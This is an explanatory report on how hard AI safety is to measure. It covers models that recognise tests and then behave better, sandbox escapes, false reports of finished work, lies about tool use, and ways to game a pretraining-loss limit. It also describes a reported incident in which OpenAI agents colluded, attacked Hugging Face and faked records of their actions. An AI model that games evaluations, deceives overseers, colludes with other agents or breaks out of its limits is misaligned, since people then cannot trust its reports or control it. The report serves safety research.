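A clean result is weaker evidence of safety when the test is less sensitive, and a test becomes less sensitive if the model can recognise it. If a model has a 10% chance of a hidden defect and an audit detects 90% of such defects, a clean result reduces that chance to 1.1%. But if a defective model recognises the audit four times out of five and then behaves perfectly, the audit detects 18% of defects, and a clean result reduces the chance only to about 8%.

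### Four reasons a test can mislead

Crash tests are a fairly good guide to how cars perform on the road, and when they are wrong, the usual result is a few accidents and a recall. Holden Karnofsky's blog post *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gives four reasons why tests of advanced AI may not work this way.

A good test result may not show that a model is safe, because the model may behave well only when it expects someone to check. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean because he hid his drug use so well. If a developer changes its training and then catches its model deceiving people less often, the model may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught. Karnofsky thinks the last change could still be useful if developers audited real use often enough. The best evidence against this worry would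 be a model that behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is in a test, and that fails surprise checks in real use no more often than it fails tests. Earlier models seemed to meet the first condition, but the latest evidence, described below, suggests that Claude Fable 5.2 does not.

A model may also act differently once it has power, like the daughters who flatter King Lear until he has given them his kingdom. Developers can currently modify or shut down a model that misbehaves, which gives a model with ambitious goals of its own a reason to behave well. It would lose that reason if nobody could stop it. Karnofsky mentions Volkswagen, which programmed engines to control their emissions fully only during laboratory tests, so they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. Inspectors can test a car on the road, but the equivalent test for an AI system would be to give it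 a real chance to seize control, which nobody can do responsibly.

Researchers can instead give models gradually larger opportunities to misbehave and see whether they misbehave more. If they didn't, it would count somewhat against the worry, although the largest opportunity would remain untested. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and newer models broke its limits much less often. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the report it published with those models in September, raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

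The third worry is that today's systems are too weak to show the problem. When Karnofsky wrote, few AI systems seemed to deceive their supervisors, and it wasn't clear that researchers could train one to do it. He compared studying safety on such systems to studying human medicine using only lab mice. This difficulty has shrunk more than the others. There are now many examples of dangerous behaviour that nobody planted, such as GPT-5.5's false reports of finished work and o3's growing tendency to follow its grader, and researchers can train models to conceal goals, as they do for auditing games. But some of the difficulty remains. Bowkis and colleagues point out that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch because the models tend to state their intentions in their visible reasoning. A method that relies on this could pass every test now and fail on a later model.

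Finally, a future system may be unlike anything anyone has seen. Karnofsky compares preparing for one to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials. If researchers repeatedly made correct predictions about what the next generation of models would do, that would be evidence against this concern. So far they haven't managed this even for capabilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would emerge at which level of prediction error. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when a somewhat better model suddenly began to solve them one after another.

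A critic of a draft of Karnofsky's essay thought it missed another problem. Developers want systems to discover facts and strategies people have overlooked, but to ignore some strategies, such as deception. Training may block the ways to deceive people that a model knows today, but a more capable model may find others. A good result would then go out of date as capability rose, even if the model had never hidden anything.

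### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic measures it partly from the model's internal activity. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a second model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the audited model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice it made. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

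Cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The size of the error in a measured failure rate depends on both:

underestimate = (a − b) × (f₀ − f₁)

Here a is the share of test runs that the model identifies as tests, and b is the share of real uses that it mistakenly identifies as tests. f₀ is its failure rate when it does not identify its situation as a test, and f₁ is the rate when it does. If the model behaves the same in both cases, the second bracket is zero and test awareness does not distort the measurement. Anthropic has published something close to a, but not the difference between f₀ and f₁.

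An outside experiment gives a rough idea of how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in a honeypot, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% of runs with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

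Suppose Fable 5.2 recognised 43% of test runs and never suspected a test in real use. Suppose also that it behaved as it did with the sentence when it recognised a test, and as it did without the sentence otherwise. A developer would then measure a cheating rate of about 22%, when the rate in real use would be 34%. For Fable 5.1, with 35% of test runs recognised, the same calculation gives a measured rate of 56% and a real-use rate of 57%. The two versions recognise tests at similar rates, but this lowers the measured cheating rate by about 12 percentage points for Fable 5.2 and only about 1 point for Fable 5.1.

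This is one experiment from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. It tested one kind of honeypot and one sentence, the one that had looked most telling in earlier work. Other results in the post support the suspicion, though. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on the benchmark peralice was developing, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But some runs that had looked like false alarms contained lies about what the code did, and Fable also exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had set up as a trap. Peralice concluded that Fable lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that it greatly improved only on the more recognisable kind of cheating.

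Anthropic's sandbox results are a useful case for asking how much of an improvement models' awareness of being tested could explain. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox: 39% for Mythos 5, 21% for Mythos 5.1, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

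In the worst case, a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and its true rate of misbehaviour is the measured rate divided by the share of runs in which it did not recognise the test. If the shares from the audits also applied in the sandbox, the true rate would be about 32% for Mythos 5.1 and 5.4% for Mythos 5.2, which is still a sixfold improvement. For test recognition to explain the whole fall, Mythos 5.2 would have had to recognise about 90% of the scenarios. That is possible, because a weakened sandbox may be easier to recognise than an ordinary conversation, and readings of a model's internal activity can miss signs of recognition. But the fall is probably at least partly real.

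Awareness of being tested might also make a measured rate too high. A model that thinks a sandbox is a puzzle may decide that escaping is the intended solution, but be more careful in a real company's systems. Anthropic says only that this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, and that it also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research. The easiest improvement would be to run every important test with and without cues that it is a test, and publish both rates.

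### Evidence that AI systems produce

Developers increasingly use AI agents to write evaluations, run experiments and review results. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could lead a company to deploy a misaligned model in good faith, even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the research. The company would want a single estimate of the probability that its next model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Since researchers can only measure proxies for this, somebody has to judge what the proxies imply. Bowkis and colleagues call this judgement a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, one that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

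Errors in AI-written research may be harder to spot than errors in human research. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose a body of research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 74 errors and miss 26. If training then removes every obvious error, reviewers find only 2 and miss 18. The number of errors they find has fallen by 97%, but the number they miss has fallen by less than a third.

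Agents may also make mistakes no person would. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. A reviewer might not think to check for this. The paper suggests that AI systems may later offer arguments that people cannot follow.

Automation could also worsen the problem of shared blind spots. Ten papers might all suggest that a new model isn't scheming, but all rest on the same theory of how AI models acquire their personalities. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong, and another thousand papers based on it would barely help.

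Copies of one AI model share weights, training data and habits, so their errors are likely to be more alike than those of a group of people. They can also produce far more papers, which makes hidden connections between the papers harder to find. Comparing papers two at a time would miss some of these connections. Others could appear suddenly, for example if several studies had assumed that a model couldn't interfere with its own training and a new model learned to do so.

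Science often recovers from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't depend on this process, because releasing a dangerous model might be what exposes the mistake. Their argument is most convincing for systems that could do irreversible harm. People do discover mistakes in weaker systems, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery.

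The paper establishes that such errors are plausible but not how common they are, and it proposes ways to find out. One group could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another could try to find them with AI help, much like an auditing game. Researchers could also ask agents to draw conclusions from studies whose results were published after the agents' training ended. A company could reduce shared blind spots by using models from several developers, although models trained on similar text with similar methods would still have some in common.

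### How a measure breaks

Goodhart's law covers several different failures, each with its own remedy. The usual classification, by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant in 2018, divides them into four kinds.

Selection is the mildest way a good result can lose value as evidence of safety. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score. If half of the variation in scores is luck, we should expect a version that scores 10 points above average to be only 5 points better than average. A second test with new questions would reveal this.

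A measure may also work in the range where people checked it but fail outside that range. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings probably failed this way once the company trained GPT-4o on them. OpenAI would have needed to check the ratings against another measure as training went on, because more data from the old range would not have helped.

A third kind of failure happens when a measure and a goal have a common cause. Careful companies tend to publish detailed safety frameworks, so publication is a sign of care. If a law made every company publish one, there would be more frameworks, but companies would be no more careful. Researchers can test for this problem by changing the measure and checking whether anything else changes.

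The last kind involves an actor with its own aims that knows how the measure works, such as a company that wants to look safe or a model that recognises a test. Larger samples don't fix this, because running 18,000 sandbox scenarios instead of 1,800 would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. It helps to keep the test secret, change it often, never train on it and have an outsider run it.

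Different kinds of misleading good results can look the same in the data. If a model's cheating rate falls after training, it may have learned to avoid cheating only in situations that resemble the training tasks, without any aim of its own. Tests in unfamiliar situations would expose that, but they would not expose a model that recognises even unfamiliar tests and avoids cheating on them.

### A limit based on prediction error

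This became a practical question in late 2026, when OpenAI proposed limiting AI development using pretraining loss, a model's average prediction error on unseen text. Researchers have trusted this measure for years. OpenAI published figures for its models back to GPT-3.5, measured on its internal code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to transform cybersecurity and mathematics once the loss fell below 0.8. The breakthroughs in mathematics came at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects more new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

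He also expects current auditing methods to become less reliable and models to recognise tests more often. He therefore proposes that companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that none of them will pass until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Finding a replacement for monitors that read a model's reasoning would be one such improvement. He argues that loss will stay useful for longer than benchmarks, which developers have exhausted one after another, because better prediction has kept bringing general improvements.

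Pachocki concedes that loss is hard to compare between companies and doesn't correspond to any particular task. Loss also leaves out whatever happens after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, since some text is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in ability.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and published his own company's curve. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that loss has three drawbacks as a limit, the first being that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability.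 That gap is roughly a year and a half of progress at the recent pace of Epoch AI's version of the index. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports Kaplan's figures that GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a loss of 0.902. A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

The commentator thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models improved enormously. He also reports a concern that a change in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted the loss curve.

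Kaplan's second objection is that the number is easy to game. Loss has remained a useful measure through decades of optimisation because companies wanted it to be low, and nobody can fake good predictions of unseen text. A limit would give companies a reason to make loss look high, and it's easy to make a model predict badly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns the letter zero probability, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A less obvious trick would be to assign 10% of the probability in every prediction to nonsense. This adds about 0.105 to the loss (−ln 0.9), so a model at 0.76 would appear to be at 0.865, close to GPT-4.5. The developer could quickly remove the nonsense later. Auditors who read the training code would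 probably notice this, but companies can also change their tokens or train on a different objective for legitimate reasons, so it may be unclear what counts as cheating.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), another Chinese report, says Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also observes that Anthropic's automated misalignment scores fell as its pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He acknowledges that evaluation awareness complicates this evidence. It appeared in 36% of audit transcripts for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Fable 5.2, so the falling scores only weakly support his point.

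Larsen and his co-authors, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, still support the limit. They think other ways of slowing development would be better and worry about overhang, in which companies keep discovering better methods that they aren't allowed to use, then catch up quickly once someone lifts or breaks the limit. They also think reinforcement learning on existing models may be enough to produce superhuman AI researchers. But a flawed standard could be improved over time, and a delay is still useful unless faster progress afterwards outweighs it.

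Kaplan would add other measures, including capability after all training, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last has already caused a dispute. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of the company's research progress. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28. That figure was for a later internal model, but he thought it close enough that Anthropic could not confidently place Mythos 5.2 below the threshold, as the company had done. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Companies can dispute a direct measure as easily as a proxy when its margin of error includes the threshold.

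Loss is therefore a good research measure but a poor limit on its own. If outside auditors checked the calculation and regulators also tested finished models, loss would at least show when a company had made a large jump in pretraining, but it would give no information about whether the resulting model is safe.

### Can researchers measure distant risks early?

Despite the four difficulties, it may be possible to measure the most serious risks before it is too late. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, argued this before ChatGPT existed. He thought researchers could create small versions of future problems and study how they grow. For example, to learn what happens when AI systems can fool their supervisors, they could use supervisors who are easy to fool, such as crowd workers with very little time.

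Steinhardt accepted that some changes are sudden, but said that measurement doesn't have to mean extending a trend line. Experiments had already shown models abruptly learning to exploit a flawed reward, which is useful evidence that a reassuring trend may not last. He also thought systematic measurement had a better record than its alternatives on surprising events. Before the 2016 US election, most polls showed a close race while most commentators dismissed Donald Trump. By December 2005, well before the 2008 financial crisis, subprime mortgages only six months old had unusually high rates of missed payments.

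Events have most clearly supported his answer to the worry that AI systems are too weak to study. Cheating, false reports and attention to graders all appeared in models that could not do catastrophic harm, and researchers could measure how these behaviours changed during training. His approach also helps with models that behave well only when observed. Peralice needed only a couple of days and one added sentence to detect a difference that did not show up in ordinary scores. If such experiments became routine, developers could correct for models' awareness of being observed, at least until models learned to recognise the experiments too.

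The approach is less helpful for predicting whether a model would seek power. Mortgage delinquencies in 2005 helped predict later defaults because borrowers were not waiting for a better moment. A model that was waiting might pass up small opportunities to gain power, leaving no early misbehaviour to measure. Researchers can still measure whether models are able to wait and conceal their intentions, which would at least show when good behaviour in small tests is no longer reassuring.

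For systems unlike any before them, measurement can mainly show that forecasts are unreliable. For example, OpenAI's loss curve was smooth but did not reveal what the next model would be able to do. That is a reason to leave a wide margin before any limit, but the curve can't show how wide it should be.

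## What do incidents and failures in real use reveal?

The most direct way to find out whether AI systems cause harm is to count the times they do. Nobody has to ask whether an incident resembles real use, as they do with a test. But the number of reported incidents is the product of four other quantities:

reported incidents = uses × failure rate × chance that someone notices × chance that someone reports it

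Suppose people use an AI system 10 million times in a year and it fails once in every 1,000 uses. If they notice a tenth of the 10,000 failures and report a tenth of the ones they notice, they file 100 reports. The next year they file 200 reports, but use has tripled. If people are as likely to notice and report failures as before, the failure rate has fallen by a third, from 1,000 to about 667 per million uses. If they have become half as likely to report what they notice, the rate has risen by a third, to about 1,333 per million.

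A lower failure rate can still mean more harm if people use the system more. In the first case, the system became more reliable, but the number of failures rose from 10,000 to 20,000.

### The public databases

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Human editors review each submission and decide whether AI played a large enough part. According to Stanford HAI, the database's yearly count stayed below 100 until 2022, then reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a 55% increase in one year. If use of AI grew by more than that in 2025, and people were as likely as before to notice and report failures, there were fewer incidents per use. There is no reliable figure for total AI use, so the database can't show whether incidents per use rose or fell.

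The count also depends on what the editors look for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 new entries for May to July 2026. The numbering in earlier roundups implies 101 entries for August to October 2025, 108 for November to January and 109 for February to April. The latest batch includes older events, such as a wrongful arrest in 2021. It also includes about 15 entries that Atherton found by searching back through local news after noticing manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

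Each entry counts as one incident, whatever its scale. The same batch includes a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part, and a name-reading system that skipped graduates at an Arizona college ceremony. Another entry covers more than 8,000 people whom the chat platform Discord reportedly banned by mistake.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which uses software to collect news stories in many languages. The software labels each event as an incident if harm occurred, or a hazard if it plausibly could. The monitor listed about 19,565 events in early December 2026. Of the nine newest entries, six were hazards, including Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction and a talk by the Greek prime minister to students about deepfakes. The total therefore rises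 when people worry more about AI, even if nothing has gone wrong.

The OECD's incident count can also fall. It dropped from about 17,629, when the newest entry was dated 14 September, to about 17,048 after the OECD added entries from 16 September, so someone must have removed or merged older ones. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is at least a rate, but its denominator is the amount of AI news, so a wave of stories about AI companies' share prices would lower it even if AI were no safer.

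Many of the incidents in these databases are deliberate misuse. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the AI Incident Database's entries by cause, classed 51% as intentional and only 2% as happening before a system's release. The totals therefore provide a good deal of information about fraud and deepfakes, but very little about failures inside AI companies.

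Surveys can measure AI incidents as a share of the organisations asked. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. These figures are better evidence of a trend than a count of news stories, but an organisation that uses AI more will also have more incidents.

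Incident databases are most useful as collections of cases. One well-documented entry proves that a kind of harm is possible, and a developer can then check whether its own safeguards would have prevented it.

### Rates from a developer's own traffic

A company that runs a chatbot knows how many replies it gives and can check a random sample of them, so it doesn't have to wait for complaints. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI. They had AI graders check samples of ChatGPT conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

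| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Misrepresents what work it has finished | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Lies about its use of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Produces hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

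To make the forecasts, the researchers took real conversations with GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user's message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. They fixed the forecasts before looking at GPT-5.4's actual rates, although OpenAI had already released the model. The method correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, but underestimated the rate of the calculator trick by a factor of 21. Across all 20 categories, it was no better than assuming no change. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer than the old rate in eight.

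GPT-5.4 misrepresented its work in about one reply in 386, while GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples on impossible coding tasks. These rates aren't directly comparable because both the models and the denominators differ. Most chat replies don't involve any work that a model could misreport. If one reply in twenty did, GPT-5.4's rate per opportunity would be about 5%. The rate per reply shows how often users will encounter the problem, but the rate per opportunity is a better guide to what will happen when people give the model more work.

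Williams and colleagues also found that rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI's adjustments to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. A small change in rates after a new release is therefore weak evidence that the new model behaves differently.

The rates exclude business customers, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and conversations with attached files, so they cover few of the settings where a model can do much damage by acting on its own. They also depend on what the graders detect. For some categories, graders read the model's reasoning, and if later models' reasoning reveals less of their intentions, the measured rate could fall while the real one stayed the same.

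Outsiders can make similar but less accurate forecasts. Estimates based on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, differed from the actual rates by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for estimates based on OpenAI's own recent data.

### What a clean record rules out

Some failures are too rare to appear in a sample. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

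e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 300 per million after 10,000 trials without a failure. At that rate, a service that gave a million replies a day would fail 300 times a day. Ruling out a failure rate above one in ten million would take about 30 million trials without a failure. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that rare.

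The rule of three often gives too low an upper bound on the failure rate, because it assumes that the checker never misses anything. If a checker catches half of all failures, the bound after 10,000 apparently clean trials is 600 per million instead of 300. Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 items from GPT-5.4's use and found none. The rule would put the upper bound at about 4 per million, but they claimed about 29 per million, because they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten different new behaviours. More developers should make this kind of adjustment.

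The assumption that trials are independent is even more doubtful. A developer might reach 10,000 trials by running 100 scenarios 100 times each. If the model nearly always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the effective number of trials is closer to 100, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. The rule also assumes that future use will resemble the trials. It won't if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, if users search for ways to make it fail, or if the developer has since released a new version.

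A thousand clean runs by agents working alone are weak evidence of how the same agents would behave in a group, where they can communicate and one agent's bad idea can spread to the rest.

### Learning from near misses

Reactor meltdowns are rare, and a regulator whose job is to prevent them cannot wait for enough of them to calculate a rate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead studies smaller failures through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which dates from 1979. Analysts take a risk model of the plant, treat the failures that occurred as certain, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed.

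Suppose a reactor's main cooling pump breaks down. The backup pump works, but it had a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If it had failed, the operators would have had a 1 in 20 chance of not restoring cooling in time:

chance of core damage = 1/100 × 1/20 = 1 in 2,000

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls an event a precursor if the chance of it leading to core damage is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if the chance is at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Nobody was hurt, but the Commission estimated the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

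Adding up these chances gives a very different result from counting events. In a hypothetical year with twenty minor events, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage, and the pump failure described above, the total is 7 in 10,000. The pump failure accounts for more than 70% of that total, although it is only one of the 21 events.

Aviation uses simpler scales. The US Federal Aviation Administration grades cases in which something is on a runway when it shouldn't be, from A (a collision was narrowly avoided) to D (there was no immediate danger). Aviation also encourages people to report mistakes. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to do this confidentially through a system run by NASA, and reporting can protect them from some penalties.

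### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skill with ExploitGym, some of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' conduct over six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluator METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research.

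They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. The behaviour looks unusual because only a few percent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board. But of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, which suggests that almost any of these agents would have taken part once it was in contact with the others.

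Some counts also depended on definitions. Under strict criteria, at least 20% of the agents in about 1,300 transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were about 50%. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, all apparently small trials. The true share is probably higher, because the AI classifier that searched for faked records missed several cases, including one by the agent that had set up the board.

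A database with one entry per event would record all this as one more attack on a technology company. The entry would omit the motive, which for most agents was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could trick it. It would also omit the cooperation among agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, although many of these had little time left or believed they had already ruined their chances. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* reports that at most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

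The agents had already worked out the answers to their tasks, but they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. If they had known that OpenAI had set up no such check, they could have submitted the answers and would probably have had no reason to attack anyone. OpenAI might then have seen only some surprisingly high scores.

### How close did it come to disaster?

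In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to maintain a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, and expects them to be capable of this within about six months. The agents might then recruit newer models and gradually take control of the company.

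One reader thought the explanation might be simpler, because communicating, hiding information or influencing its evaluator may help a system that tries very hard to complete a task. This fits the main motive the investigators found, but not the behavior of the many agents that helped others without any benefit to their own tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told NPR that a related breach of OpenAI's own systems was "much more concerning" than the one at Hugging Face. The incidents fell below the threshold at which California law requires companies to report them, even though California is among more than 15 states investigating OpenAI.

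Cotra's figure describes a distance, not a probability of takeover, and there is no agreed scale for that distance. A nuclear analyst would try to list the remaining safeguards and estimate each one's chance of failing. If five more safeguards would have had to fail, and each had a 20% chance of failing, the chance of disaster was about 1 in 3,000. At 50% each, it was about 1 in 32, roughly a hundred times higher. Nobody has data that would favour either estimate. Both also assume that the failures are independent, which is unlikely, because a group of agents able to defeat one safeguard is probably better than average at defeating the next.

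The calculation is especially hard partly because it is unclear what stopped the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face cut off access, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. The cause matters because a safeguard working as designed would be much more reassuring than a coincidence.

The other question is how far the agents would have gone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists this among the questions METR wants investigators to answer after such incidents, but it was outside the scope of the July investigation. The most useful experiment would be to run the same model in simulations with weaker safeguards. However, the investigators had no access to the internal model mainly responsible, and OpenAI says it has encrypted that model and put it away, a sensible precaution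 that makes the experiment impossible for now.

A coarse scale like the one for runways would be easier to create. Investigators could grade each incident by which safeguards failed, whether the agents tried to deceive people, how long it took anyone to notice, and whether a deliberate measure or luck ended it. Two groups could grade the same incidents separately to see whether they agreed. The scale would keep a serious near miss from counting the same as a fake celebrity video, though it wouldn't give a probability of catastrophe.

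Any such scale needs investigators who can see the evidence. The report appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, and one reader there wanted neutral investigators to have "NTSB-level access", referring to the US agency that investigates air accidents. In this case OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details from the report, although it shared over a thousand full transcripts and invited the investigators back twice. Wijk and colleagues say they knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting choices, though they stand by their conclusions.

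Counts of known incidents depend on what companies report. According to NPR, another group of researchers found that OpenAI agents had been using a German website to communicate since May, and concluded that the company appeared to know but had not disclosed it. If companies can withhold such events, a yearly drop in known near misses may only reflect less reporting.

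## Can expert judgement turn indicators into estimates of risk?

After the Hugging Face attack, nobody had data on how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail. Similar data are missing for most questions about harm from AI. Benchmarks, audits and incident counts describe how AI systems behave, but a regulator wants to know how much harm to expect, so someone has to judge how much harm the indicators imply.

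Other industries ask experts for estimates when they don't have enough data. For a 1990 study of five nuclear power plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission spent several years collecting estimates of hundreds of quantities from several hundred experts. Such studies use structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' numerical judgements. It can't make up for what the experts don't know, but it makes it harder for one confident person to sway the group and leaves a record that others can check.

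### Asking experts for a number

The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Every expert receives the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026, *Scalable Delphi*). A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, and the experts revise their answers. The process repeats until the answers settle. A study with three rounds typically takes three or four months.

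The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a shorter variant. Experts investigate the question alone and make a private estimate, discuss one another's answers, and then make a second private estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, for example by averaging them. The discussion lets experts share evidence and discover whether they have understood the question in the same way. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) stress in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* that it is not meant to produce a consensus.

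Instead of a single guess, IDEA asks each expert for four numbers:

- the lowest plausible value
- the highest plausible value
- a best guess
- how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest

Hubbard fixes the confidence at 90% and asks people for a range to match. Under IDEA, experts choose the range and then say how sure they are of it, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. Suppose an expert's best guess for a criminal group's chance of success is 40%, with a range of 30% to 55% and a confidence of 70%. A simple way to compare this with other experts' answers is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 90 ÷ 70, which gives a 90% interval of about 27% to 59%.

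### Building a model of risk

Large AI companies mostly manage extreme risks by setting thresholds for what a model can do and adding safeguards when a model crosses one. These thresholds measure a source of harm rather than the harm itself, so a company can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a six-step method for estimating the harm, which the team developed by working on cyberattacks. Malcolm Murray of the nonprofit SaferAI led both this work and the earlier mapping study.

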